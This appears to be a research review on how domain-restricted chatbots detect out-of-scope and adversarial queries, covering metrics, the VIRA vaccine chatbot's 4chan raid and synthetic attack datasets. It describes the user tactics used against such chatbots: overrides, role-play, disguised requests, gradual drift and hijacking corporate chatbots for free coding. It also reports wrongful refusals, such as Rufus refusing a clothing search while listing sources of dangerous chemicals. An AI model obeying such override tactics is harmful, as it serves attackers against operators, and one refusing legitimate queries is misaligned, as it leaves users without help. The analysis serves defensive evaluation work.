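# Out-of-scope and adversarial user queries to domain-restricted chatbots: types, detection and evidence

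## What counts as out of scope, and how is detection measured?

A domain-restricted chatbot answers questions on one subject or task, such as vaccines, bank accounts or a city's services, and declines the rest. Operators put these chatbots on public websites and in messaging apps, where people can type anything. A query is out of scope if the operator did not mean the chatbot to answer it or the chatbot lacks the means to, as when someone asks a bank's chatbot for football results. A query is adversarial if the user wrote it to make the chatbot answer wrongly, harmfully or outside its subject. A query can be out of scope without being adversarial, since many people do not know what a given chatbot covers. Users can also write adversarial queries that stay within the chatbot's subject.

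What an unwanted query can do depends on how the chatbot produces its replies.

### How the chatbots produce their replies

The older chatbot design is based on intents, which are things a user may want, such as to check a balance or to learn whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy. Developers list the intents, collect several phrasings of each, and train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. For every incoming query, the classifier gives each intent a confidence score, and the chatbot sends the reply that staff wrote beforehand for the highest-scoring intent. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes VIRA, a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot that covered 181 intents with expert-vetted replies. VIRA used a word list to screen for profanity and another classifier to pick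 out greetings and similar messages, and it sent a stock response when a query matched no intent well enough. A chatbot of this kind can only send prewritten replies, but it sends the wrong one when the classifier mistakes an out-of-scope query for a known intent.

Until 2019, public datasets contained only queries that fitted one of the listed intents, so they gave developers little help in measuring how well a classifier rejected out-of-scope queries. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset to fill this gap, which later papers call CLINC150. Paid crowd workers wrote 22,500 queries for 150 intents in ten areas, from banking to cooking, and the researchers added 1,200 queries that fitted none of them. Some of these came from workers' mistakes and others from prompts on other topics, and they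 resemble the in-scope queries in length and style. Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote to out-of-scope prompts were out of scope, so collecting them took care. The best classifier named the right intent for about 96% of in-scope queries, but no system recognised more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones, which explains why the dataset became a standard.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) replaces the prewritten replies with answers that a language model composes from a knowledge base, a fixed set of documents. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG chatbot in live use that helps biologists submit protein structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The developers split their documents into overlapping passages of up to 2,000 characters and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning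 close together. When a message arrives, a language model classifies it as on or off topic and rewrites a follow-up question so that it makes sense without the earlier conversation. The system then computes the question's embedding, fetches the 30 nearest passages and keeps eight that are relevant and do not repeat one another. A language model writes the reply from those eight, with instructions to cite its documents and to state when they do not contain enough information.

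This kind of retrieval always returns the passages nearest to the query, even if none are close. Without a threshold or a judgement of relevance, an out-of-scope query therefore retrieves loosely related passages, and the model may write a fluent answer that they do not support.

The simplest design has no knowledge base. The operator restricts a general language model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) built 21 test chatbots this way. Each prompt gave the chatbot's role, the behaviour it allowed and forbade, rules for resisting manipulation, a fallback reply for out-of-scope queries and a few example exchanges. Such a chatbot can draw on everything the model learned in training, so it may well answer an off-topic question correctly. The answer still counts as a failure because the operator had forbidden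 it.

### Where the boundary runs

These designs can lead to different definitions of scope, based on what the knowledge base can answer, the subject of the query, or the operator's policy. The same query may be in scope under one definition but not another.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines a query as out of domain, its term for out of scope, if the documents in the knowledge base cannot support a grounded answer. This definition suits RAG systems well, but nobody can apply it by looking at the query alone. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran 1,000 real user queries against the Danish national encyclopedia with five search methods. Plain embedding search found sources for 62.6% of the queries. A method that needs more computation, in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system looks for articles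 resembling it, found sources for 86.4%. So at least 238 queries looked unanswerable with one method and answerable with the other, even though both searched the same articles. Because the system defers whenever a search returns nothing, the choice of search method determined whether those queries were in scope. Hussain and Nielbo also tried to predict from a query's wording whether it would need the second method, but their hand-written rules and three kinds of trained model all did badly on real queries.

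Defining scope by subject is easier than defining it by what the chatbot can answer, but it classifies some queries differently. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), who worked on IBM's Watson platform for building chatbots, give the example in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* of a chatbot that sells phones and knows "galaxy" as the name of one. A sentence about a galaxy of gas, dust and stars contains the right word but has nothing to do with phones, so it is out of scope under either definition. A question about the latest Galaxy S model is about phones, but the chatbot has no reply for it, so it is out of scope only under the second definition. Qian and colleagues count both as out of scope and find queries like the phone question harder to detect because they closely resemble the ones the chatbot can handle.

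Live traffic contains many such queries. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that users sent to three commercial chatbots over 15 days. One customer of a fitness-supplement shop asked whether a diabetic patient could take a product. The question was relevant to the shop, but it was labelled out of scope because no intent covered it. Questions from a mattress shop's customers about how deliveries would work under a COVID-19 lockdown got the same label.

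Some domains also have clearer boundaries than others. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), a comparison of RAG designs, reports that a system distinguished valid from invalid queries more reliably in finance and English grammar than in general fact-checking. Almost any sentence containing a factual claim could fall within the scope of general fact-checking.

Finally, the questions a chatbot is allowed to answer can differ from those its documents cover. The Protein Data Bank help desk includes internal staff documents in its knowledge base because they help explain the submission process. Its system prompt bars eleven categories of content, including staff names and the identifiers of internal systems, so the chatbot has to decline a question about one of these even if it is on topic and the documents fully answer it. The topic check also allows questions on structural biology methods in general,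 including techniques that the documents never mention.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues combine two of these boundaries in a table, with rows for whether the knowledge base supports an answer and columns for whether policy permits one.

| | Policy permits an answer | Policy forbids an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base supports an answer | Answer from the documents | Refuse, by means of a separate policy filter |
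| Knowledge base does not support an answer | Abstain or redirect the user | Abstain, and optionally flag the query |

Their detectors address only the rows, so they can miss a harmful question on the chatbot's own subject. For example, a user might ask a chatbot on substance use how to hide drug use from a doctor, and the chatbot's documents might cover drug testing. This query belongs in the top right cell. A scope detector is correct to accept it, so any refusal has to come from the policy filter. A high detection rate for out-of-scope queries therefore doesn't measure how a chatbot handles harmful requests in general.

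A harmless off-topic question, such as asking a vaccine chatbot for sports results, goes in the bottom row, but its column depends on what "policy" means. If policy covers only rules against harmful content, the question goes in the left column. Lei and colleagues use the word for everything the operator has placed off limits, including other subjects, which puts the question in the right column. The chatbot declines in either case, but the difference matters to an operator who acts on flags, because under the wider meaning a user who merely misunderstood the chatbot's purpose is flagged as a suspect.

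Loaded statements are the hardest to place in the table. One sample query from Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' vaccine data is the assertion that COVID-19 vaccines cause brain inflammation. This is not a question, and a sound knowledge base will not support the claim but may well contain a vetted reply to the worry behind it. When Gretz and colleagues collected training examples for VIRA, they asked for questions or comments that a user might make about each concern, so they plainly wanted such messages answered. A chatbot meant for people who doubt vaccines would defeat its purpose if it treated every expression of doubt as out of scope. An evaluator who labels hostile statements as out of scope will get a different detection rate for the same detector than one who does not.

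A test set may also not match the stated definition of scope. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues define scope by the knowledge base, but they took the out-of-domain queries for their main test sets from other subject areas. Those sets measure how well a detector separates vaccine questions from, say, programming questions. They provide little evidence of whether it can detect a vaccine question that the documents cannot answer, which the galaxy example suggests is the harder task.

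### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each query a score and compare it with a threshold to decide whether to answer or refuse. On the IBM platform, a query counted as out of scope if its final confidence fell below 0.2, and Qian and colleagues note that few chatbot designers changed this default. *EverydayGPT* (2026) describes a question-answering system that refuses a query if its distance from the nearest stored passage exceeds a threshold near 1.5. The system refused a request to define cross-entropy, a legitimate machine-learning question, because its distance was 1.52. It accepted a question about who invented backpropagation, which had a distance of 1.48, but retrieved an unrelated passage. No threshold would have handled both queries correctly, because the one that should have been answered had a greater distance than the one that should have been refused.

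The measures are easiest to define with an example. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 queries, 2% of them out of scope, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of the out-of-scope queries and 95% of the legitimate ones. It catches 190 of the 200 out-of-scope queries and misses 10. It accepts 9,310 of the 9,800 legitimate queries and refuses 490.

- The detection rate, which many papers call out-of-scope recall, is the share of out-of-scope queries that the detector catches: 190 of 200, or 95%.
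- The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate queries that it refuses: 490 of 9,800, or 5%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: 9,500 of 10,000, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of refusals that are justified: 190 of 680, or 28%.

So nearly three out of four users who see a refusal had asked something legitimate, even though every other figure looks excellent. This happens because the base rate, the share of queries that are out of scope, is low. Legitimate queries are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 95% of the out-of-scope ones. If *p* is the out-of-scope share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false refusal rate, then precision equals *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For nine in ten refusals to be justified at a base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 95%, the false refusal rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

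Accuracy does not reveal the problem. A chatbot with no detector, which accepts every query, is right on 98% of these queries, three percentage points more than the detector.

The 2% share is an assumption, and real shares can be far higher. According to the counts in *HINT3*, Arora and colleagues labelled about 42% of first messages to the mattress shop out of scope, 54% of those to the supplement shop and 72% of those to the online gaming site Powerplay11. These figures include messages that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script, which the annotators marked as out of scope regardless of content. The figures also reflect how few intents the chatbots had, between 21 and 59. Even so, we cannot assume that unwanted queries are always rare. The table below applies the same imaginary detector, right 95% of the time on both in-scope and out-of-scope queries, to 10,000 queries at several base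 rates.

| Setting | Out-of-scope share | Caught | Wrongly refused | Refusals that are justified | Accuracy of refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% | 2% |
| CLINC150 test set | 18% | 1,727 | 409 | 81% | 18% |
| Mattress shop | 42% | 3,972 | 291 | 93% | 42% |
| Evenly split test set | 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 50% |
| Powerplay11 | 72% | 6,842 | 140 | 98% | 72% |

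Many test sets, including the main ones in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, are split evenly between in-scope and out-of-scope queries. Precision on such a set is a poor estimate of precision for a chatbot whose users mostly stay on topic.

The last column gives a baseline that any reported accuracy has to exceed. A detector that refuses every query catches all the out-of-scope ones, so its detection rate is 100% and its accuracy equals the out-of-scope share of the test set. If a test set consists only of attacks, refusing everything scores 100% on both measures. Refusing everything also produces a false refusal rate of 100%, but readers can see this only if the researchers test legitimate queries and report the result.

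Real methods can move towards this baseline of refusing everything and score higher as a result. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) compares a new detector with an earlier one on the Powerplay11 data. The earlier method caught 95% of out-of-scope queries but handled only 41% of in-scope ones correctly, while the new one caught 75% and handled 56%. The earlier method still won on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 0.739 to 0.710. Zaera and colleagues attribute this to the test set, about 68% of which was out of scope by their count, and they doubt that such an unbalanced method has much practical use. Lei and colleagues avoid the problem with an "operational safety" score, which averages acceptance of in-scope queries and refusal of out-of-scope ones in such a way that refusing everything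 earns zero.

Whether it is worse to accept an out-of-scope query or to refuse a legitimate one is partly a judgement about users. Larson and colleagues reported recall but not precision, reasoning that a wrongly accepted query gets a completely wrong answer, whereas a wrongly refused one gets a fallback message that invites the user to try again. That is reasonable if false refusals are rare and users are patient, but false refusals may not be rare in live use. One version of Zaera and colleagues' detector, tested on 6,492 real utterances from an assistant already in service, caught 70% of out-of-scope queries with a precision of 0.508, so about half of its refusals were of legitimate requests. False refusals also affect businesses through the containment rate, the share of conversations that a chatbot handles without passing them to a human agent. According to Qian and colleagues, performance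 on in-scope queries predicts that rate better than any other measure available before launch.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen out-of-scope query a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-scope one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Because AUROC does not depend on the base rate, researchers can compare it across test sets with different mixtures of queries, but operators cannot use it alone to predict how many refusals will be justified. It also does not measure performance at the threshold an operator would use. For example, the best method in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* reached an AUROC of about 0.93 over all test sets, but when the threshold was set to accept at least 95% of in-scope queries,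 it also accepted 27% of out-of-scope ones.

Qian and colleagues list that 27% as a false positive rate because they treat "in scope" as the positive class. If "out of scope" is the positive class instead, a false positive is a legitimate query that the chatbot refused. Readers comparing two papers therefore first need to check which error "false positive" refers to in each.

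## What unwanted queries do public chatbots receive?

People send chatbots unwanted queries for many reasons, and the best response depends on the reason. Someone who asks a vaccine chatbot when the pharmacy closes would find a phone number useful, while someone trying to make it swear needs no answer. The table sorts unwanted queries by what the user wants, with examples for an imaginary vaccine chatbot.

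| Type | What the user wants or does | Harmless example | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest question outside the subject | Wants an answer and does not know what the chatbot covers | When does the pharmacy close? | No |
| Question the knowledge base cannot answer | Wants an answer on the right subject, but the documents lack it | Does the vaccine work against a variant first reported this week? | No |
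| Small talk and gibberish | Wants to be polite, try the chatbot out or pass the time | "Good morning", or a row of random letters | No |
| Insults and trolling | Wants to vent, offend or provoke | "You are a useless machine" | Only if the user is trying to make the chatbot misbehave |
| Loaded or conspiratorial statement | Wants to voice a suspicion or push a claim | "The vaccine contains a microchip" | Usually not |
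| Use as a free general assistant | Wants work that a paid AI service would do | A request for a job application letter | Only if the user tries to get round a restriction |
| Probing | Wants to learn the chatbot's hidden instructions, model or data | "Which company's language model are you?" | Depends on what the user is trying to obtain |
| Override or assigned role | Tells the chatbot to drop its rules or play a character without them | A request to become a pirate who only discusses ships | Yes |
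| Disguised request | Rewords an off-topic request to look on topic | A homework problem on percentages, rewritten to be about vaccination rates | Yes |
| Gradual drift | Leaves the subject in small steps over several messages | A conversation that moves from vaccines to needles to tattoo designs | Only if deliberate |

Overrides, disguises and gradual drift describe how a user asks, and the other types describe what the user wants, so one query can belong to several types. For example, a student who wants homework help may ask the vaccine chatbot directly, tell it to act as a tutor (an override), or rewrite the problem to mention vaccines (a disguise). All three requests have the same aim, but the direct one is not adversarial.

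A query's wording may not reveal the user's aim, because a frightened person and a troll can both type that the vaccine contains a microchip. *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025), another version of *Knowing When Not to Answer*, treats malicious queries as a subset of out-of-domain ones. This does not hold for a troll whose message is about vaccines and matches a reply in the knowledge base.

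### Honest questions, small talk and suspicion

The developers of VIRA, the COVID-19 vaccine chatbot that Johns Hopkins University built with IBM, released its conversation logs, which contain examples of most of the innocent types. For *VIRATrustData*, Friedman, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers judge how much trust users' messages showed. The messages they rated neutral were mostly about COVID-19 itself and not about vaccines, such as one asking whether to wear a mask indoors. That is an honest question that falls outside a narrow definition of VIRA's subject, but the developers defined the subject more widely and included intents about general safety precautions.

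Users can also ask on-topic questions that the knowledge base doesn't yet cover. Gretz and colleagues tracked VIRA's users month by month and found that interest in how well the vaccines worked against the Omicron variant rose in December 2021 and January 2022. When VIRA launched in July 2021, nobody could have written a reply about Omicron. The developers monitored incoming queries and added intents as new concerns appeared, so a question with no answer one month could have one the next. A detector trained on what VIRA covered in July could easily have kept rejecting Omicron questions after staff had written replies to them.

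VIRA answered a greeting by asking for the user's thoughts on the vaccines, which takes little effort and leads back to the subject. When no intent matched well enough, VIRA showed a menu of the three closest ones. The menu also had an option for a concern that none of the three addressed and another for a message that expressed no concern. Users who chose one of these were in effect labelling their own queries, and the developers used such feedback to improve the system.

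VIRA's developers wanted it to receive suspicious and conspiratorial messages, among others. Fierce Biotech's *No microchips here* gave questions about microchips, altered DNA and infertility as examples of what the chatbot was for. The final list of intents includes a microchip that manipulates people, changes to DNA, the fear of becoming a guinea pig and the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause brain inflammation.

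Even people find it hard to tell a distrustful question from an ordinary one. Friedman and colleagues counted "Are there side effects" as neutral and "Isn't the vaccine unsafe because of side effects?" as distrustful, and they note that such messages differ mostly in tone. They also found a few doubtful labels, including a "distrustful" label on a user's question about how safe the vaccines are.

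Labeling suspicious messages as attacks can misclassify questions that a chatbot is meant to answer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prompted a language model to write adversarial queries, which they used as out-of-domain examples. One query was whether COVID vaccines install microchips, but VIRA's developers had prepared a reply to that concern. A detector that accepted the question would be marked wrong, even though VIRA's operators wanted the chatbot to answer it.

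### VIRA and the raid of July 2021

Johns Hopkins and IBM unveiled the chatbot VIRA on 1 July 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Johns Hopkins, IBM launch AI chatbot to combat COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. They hoped to reach people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, especially young adults from communities that the disease had hit disproportionately. VIRA was available on its own website and on pages run by health departments, advocacy groups and health care facilities.

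VIRA's developers drew the first intents from Twitter posts, audience questions at online public forums and existing FAQ pages, and the list grew to 181. The experts who wrote the replies kept each to 280 characters or fewer. VIRA's profanity list could catch crude insults but would miss a hostile claim phrased politely.

On 29 and 30 July, four weeks after the launch, VIRA received a burst of toxic messages. Gretz and colleagues presume that the senders were trying to break the system. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues later used messages from what they call a 4chan attack on VIRA, named after the anonymous message board. The two papers seem to describe the same event, because the 4chan messages are missing from the standard VIRA logs, and 29 and 30 July are the days that Gretz and colleagues removed. João Sedoc of New York University co-wrote both papers, so the later team probably had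 direct knowledge of the episode. The senders cannot be identified from the logs alone, because VIRA did not store IP addresses or phone numbers.

The attack was entirely in English. Its messages seem to have been short and often phrased as statements, since Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered their language model towards brief queries and statements to match the style of the 4chan data. They also labelled 201 of the 4chan messages by hand as in or out of domain, which suggests they thought some might be on topic, as people trying to provoke a vaccine chatbot may choose to talk about vaccines.

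The raiders could do only limited damage because VIRA could send only prewritten vaccine messages, which at worst did not fit the query. The same raid on a chatbot that composes its own answers could have led it to produce offensive text under the university's name.

### The two missing days

Gretz and colleagues released 8,088 dialogues from July 2021 to May 2022 and state that they left out the two days. This was reasonable because they wanted a record of people's real concerns about vaccines, and the missing messages would have added little but abuse. They also masked suspected toxic words in the rest of the data.

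Researchers can still overlook the gap because the official data sheet for the logs, the International Vaccine Access Center's *Vaccine Information Resource Assistant (VIRA) Conversation Corpus*, describes them as "a dump of all logs" from the period and does not mention the excluded days. Someone who read the data sheet but not the paper would assume the logs were complete and conclude that users rarely attacked VIRA.

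A two-day raid can substantially change the share of a chatbot's recorded messages that are toxic. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 messages a day for 300 days, 2% of them toxic, and then 1,000 messages a day during a two-day raid, 60% of them toxic. In the full record, 1,800 of 32,000 messages are toxic, or 5.6%. If the operator removes the raid, 600 of 30,000 are toxic, or 2%. The shorter record omits two thirds of the toxic messages and the only days on which most messages were toxic.

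The same gap distorts estimates of how a detector will perform. The detector in the previous section's worked example is right 95% of the time on wanted and unwanted queries alike. If toxic messages were the only unwanted ones, about 28% of its refusals would be justified on an ordinary day and about 97% on a raid day. A test on the public logs would measure its performance only on ordinary days. The test would also not cover the types of message that arrive in a raid, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that detectors did worse on the 4chan messages than on ordinary off-topic queries.

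The number of missing messages is uncertain. *Vaccine chatbot answers public health questions* (Johns Hopkins News-Letter, April 2022) reported that VIRA had had over 10,000 users and received over 40,000 messages. The released logs cover a slightly longer period but contain only 28,202 user turns, including clicks on the feedback menu. The difference of roughly 12,000 cannot be used to estimate the raid's size, because the newspaper's total may include VIRA's own replies and messages to its Spanish version, which existed by then.

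### Free coding help, probing and overrides

Unlike VIRA, chatbots built on general language models can often write computer programs, and some users treat them as free substitutes for paid AI services. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, from April 2026, describes an apparent epidemic of such use, although two of its examples were probably false. Viral posts claimed that users had persuaded McDonald's customer-service chatbot to debug Python code. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. A similar story had spread in March about Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot. A company spokeswoman said that the post was Photoshopped and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code.

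That denial is hard to reconcile with a later report. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported in June that a developer had turned Pepper into a coding assistant and shown others how to do the same with other companies' chatbots. According to InternetUA's *Спеціально для програмістів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Gizmodo article, one programmer studied how the service worked and found a way to use it without an access key, and a technologist in Brooklyn then connected it to a popular programming tool. More than 800 people marked the project as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub before Chipotle changed its service to stop this kind of use.

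Pepper probably did answer programming questions, although the March screenshot may still have been a fake. Software that other programmers could download and try is better evidence than an image, and Chipotle would have had little reason to change a service that could not write code.

According to InternetUA, lawyers told Gizmodo that the project probably did not break the main US computer-crime law, since anyone could use Pepper for free. One compared the project to taking too many free samples in a shop. The operator still pays for the computing, even if no user breaks the law and every answer is harmless.

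Users of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus have both probed how it works and tried to override its limits. Fast Company reports that in late 2025, Reddit users worked out that Rufus ran on Anthropic's language model Claude and that Amazon used a simple keyword filter to block general use. People may ask which model a chatbot runs on out of idle curiosity, and VIRA even had an intent for questions about what it could do, but knowing how a filter works is more useful to someone who wants to get past it. Some of the Reddit users claimed to have got past the filter by arguing with Rufus or telling it to stop refusing, and then to have used the model for free. These are the users' own claims, so they are better evidence that people attempt overrides than of how often the attempts succeed.

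In one exchange when researchers tested Rufus, it wrongly refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, but then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals, a request it should have refused. A check on the subject alone might well have accepted that request, because asking where to buy something looks like a shopping question whatever the product is.

Disguised requests are harder to document in live traffic. Someone who reads a question about vaccination rates in a log has to guess whether it is a disguised homework request. Researchers who write both the original request and its disguised version know the aim of each, so tests such as those of Lei and colleagues are a better source on disguised requests than incident reports.

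Gradual drift raises a similar difficulty. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposed design for protecting government chatbots, describes attackers who begin with harmless questions and escalate step by step, referring back to the chatbot's earlier replies. A check that examines each message separately may miss this. But ordinary users also change topic during a conversation. In a sample dialogue from VIRA, a user asks about side effects while breastfeeding and then about pregnancy. VIRA's dialogues averaged only 3.5 user turns, so a typical conversation leaves little room for gradual escalation.

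Some well-known chatbot failures involve queries that the operator wanted. Patil presents two failures as consequences of weak security. New York City's MyCity chatbot advised businesses to break housing and employment rules before the city shut it down, and Air Canada's chatbot invented advice, which led to a ruling that organisations are liable for what their chatbots tell people. Patil's descriptions of both cases involve bad advice but no attacker. A business owner who asks a city's chatbot about the city's rules is using it as the operator intended, so even a perfect filter for out-of-scope and adversarial queries would have let the question through.

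### How common each type is

News reports show that a type of query exists, but not what share of traffic it makes up. Researchers can calculate that share from logs, although the result depends on which messages they removed first. The table gives figures for VIRA and those of Arora and colleagues for three commercial chatbots.

| What was counted | Share | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| VIRA: messages with at most one readable word, over 250 characters long, or containing many symbols | At most about 10% of free-text messages | The raid |
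| VIRA: small talk and messages flagged as toxic | About 7% of the remaining messages | The raid and most one-word messages |
| VIRA: distrust of the vaccine or of institutions | 25% of 3,025 messages | The raid and every dialogue with a profanity flag |
| VIRA: distrust of the chatbot itself | 1% of the same messages | The same |
| Three commercial chatbots: out-of-scope queries of all kinds | 42% to 72% of first messages | Later messages |

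The 10% and 7% figures are estimates from the sizes of Gretz and colleagues' data sets. The researchers started with 20,304 free-text messages, removed those that were too short, too long or too full of symbols, and split the rest evenly into training and test halves. The test half contains 9,117 messages, so about 18,200 remained after this first step, which removed about 10%. The researchers then removed small talk and toxic messages from the training half only, which left 8,444 messages, 673 (about 7%) fewer than in the test half. The 7% figure combines greetings with insults and misses one-word insults.

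Friedman and colleagues selected messages more strictly. They took at most one message from each dialogue, and seven workers judged each message. They kept only messages on which at least 60% of the workers agreed about the level of trust, so some of the most ambiguous ones are missing. They also dropped every dialogue that contained suspected profanity, so the 1% is a share among comparatively polite users. Typical messages in the 1% asked who was paying the chatbot or complained that it had not answered the question, and such complaints may well be justified.

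The 25% figure is the most useful for the operator of a health chatbot, because a filter that treated distrust of the vaccine as a sign of an attack would have refused about a quarter of the messages in this sample. Those messages came from the people VIRA's developers wanted to reach.

Researchers cannot measure out-of-scope queries by counting the queries a chatbot failed to match to an intent, because chatbots also fail to match some in-scope queries. VIRA's classifier recognised the right intent for only 77% of the test phrasings that crowd workers had written for VIRA's intents. It matched the rest to the wrong intent or to none.

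None of these counts gives a separate share for requests for free general help, probing, overrides, disguised requests or deliberate drift. VIRA's logs probably contain few such queries, because the logs end in May 2022, months before ChatGPT made general AI assistants popular. Users also had little reason to ask a chatbot with prewritten replies for code or try to make it abandon its role.

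## How are simulated attacks built?

Developers often have to test a chatbot before it has any users, and even a deployed chatbot's logs may contain few attacks, as VIRA's do. Researchers therefore build their own test queries. They borrow questions from other subjects, prompt a language model to write hostile ones, or have a model rewrite harmless ones. Every query needs a label, such as in scope or out of scope, and if the label is wrong, a detector's correct decision is scored as an error.

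### Questions borrowed from other subjects

The easiest out-of-scope queries to obtain are ordinary questions about other subjects. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gathered queries from 16 domains: COVID-19 vaccines, substance use, eight topics, such as chess and cooking, from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and six, such as law and finance, from MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. They treated each domain in turn as the chatbot's subject, counting its own queries as in scope and an equal number from the other domains as out of scope. They used 90% of the queries to train detectors and 10% to test them.

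People wrote these questions for their own reasons, so the wording is natural. Nobody has to label them one by one, because a query's source determines its label. But this method misses overlaps between domains. A biology question about how viruses mutate would count as out of scope for a vaccine chatbot, even though the chatbot's documents may well answer it. Trained detectors are also tested on the same 15 out-of-scope subjects used in training, so their scores may not carry over to new subjects.

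Lei and colleagues took the questions for *OffTopicEval* from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to accounting. They wanted factual questions with one right answer and excluded categories such as moral disputes, because a chatbot's reply to an opinion question can be hard to classify as an answer or a refusal.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, then classified each question as inside or outside the subject of one randomly chosen test chatbot, based on that chatbot's system prompt. Lei and colleagues kept the 3,351 out-of-scope questions that had fewer than 30 words, including the answer options, because short questions are easier to rewrite.

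They then put all 3,351 questions to all 21 chatbots, making 70,371 combinations. The small model had checked each question against only one chatbot, so it had covered less than 5% of these. A question on nutrition could have passed the filter because it was paired with a hotel-booking chatbot, and then been used as an off-topic question for a chatbot that helps patients manage their medicines. The filter's instructions also favoured "out of scope" in ambiguous cases, so doubtful questions tended to stay in. The resulting error is probably small, because the test chatbots have narrow tasks and the patient chatbot may not give diagnoses anyway, but its size can't be determined from checking each question against one chatbot.

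The in-scope queries, which measure false refusals, went through a stricter check. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 for each chatbot, and three annotators classified each one. Lei and colleagues replaced any query that an annotator judged out of scope, so all three agreed on every query in the final set. The prompt for these queries also asked for multiple-choice questions so that a chatbot couldn't tell the two groups apart by format, although few bank customers would phrase a question that way.

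### Queries written by a language model

Borrowed questions are rarely hostile, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write hostile ones. They gave it questions from the logs of the chatbot VIRA, along with VIRA's replies. They then asked for queries that VIRA should not answer and that might mislead a weaker chatbot into a wrong or harmful reply, as well as toxic queries unrelated to COVID-19.

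The first queries were too wordy, so the researchers wrote a second version of the prompt to bring the style closer to the 4chan messages. It had two extra sentences, one asking for concise questions and the other favouring statements. They ran both versions repeatedly until they had more unique queries than the 515 in their COVID-19 set, ending with 560. The queries vary in length, form and relation to COVID-19, and the table paraphrases one example of each combination.

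| Length and form | Related to COVID-19 | Unrelated to COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose question | How vaccines alter DNA and so lead to cancer | Whether to ban religious beliefs that conflict with science |
| Verbose statement | Vaccines belong to a worldwide surveillance scheme | Overpopulation is a myth that serves to control people |
| Brief question | Whether vaccines install microchips | Whether some religions are false |
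| Brief statement | Vaccines kill more people than COVID-19 does | Some cultures are better than others |

Each generated query took its label from the prompt that produced it, so all 560 counted as out of scope. That label is reasonable for the queries in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the question about altered DNA counted as out of scope even though VIRA had a prepared reply to that fear, as it did for the microchip question discussed earlier.

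Adjusting the prompt to match 4chan also limits what the set can show. The researchers could steer GPT-4o towards the style of a real attack because they already had messages from one. A developer whose chatbot has never been attacked has no such examples to copy, and would probably have kept the wordy first version.

The in-scope queries can also introduce bias. To test a complete RAG system, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues combined 150 real 4chan messages with 150 COVID-19 queries that GPT-4o had reworded, keeping as little of the original wording as possible. Because a language model worded all the in-scope queries and anonymous message-board users wrote all the out-of-scope ones, a detector could separate the two partly by writing style, without determining whether the knowledge base held an answer.

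A set written for a vaccine chatbot is of little use to the developer of a tax or housing chatbot. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, describes a way to generate data for many subjects at once. Each item contains a system prompt, a user prompt and a label for whether the user prompt is on topic for that system prompt. The same request for Python code can therefore be on topic for a programming tutor and off topic for a healthcare policy chatbot.

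Chua and colleagues first defined an off-topic user prompt as one that is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. They also listed difficult cases, such as very short prompts, prompts in several languages and attempts to get round the restriction. GPT-4o then wrote system prompts, with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. To reduce repetition, the researchers varied the subject, style and length they asked for, added random words to the instructions and changed the settings that control how varied the model's output is. They produced more than two million pairs of system and user prompts, half on-topic and half off-topic, and used 17,201 in their main test.

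The instructions given to GPT-4o also determined the labels. If it was told to write an off-topic prompt but produced a borderline one, the pair still counted as off-topic. Chua and colleagues mention that developers can add simple automatic filters and human review to remove poor examples. Without such a review, nobody knows how many labels are wrong. A model told to write something off-topic may also produce an obvious change of subject, such as a request for a computer program, which would leave few examples near the boundary.

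Chua and colleagues warn that generated data may reflect the style of the model that wrote it, so they also tested their detectors on 326 pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 29,635 from Llama 3.1. These tests can expose a detector that has merely learned GPT-4o's style, but not one that relies on stylistic patterns shared by all these models.

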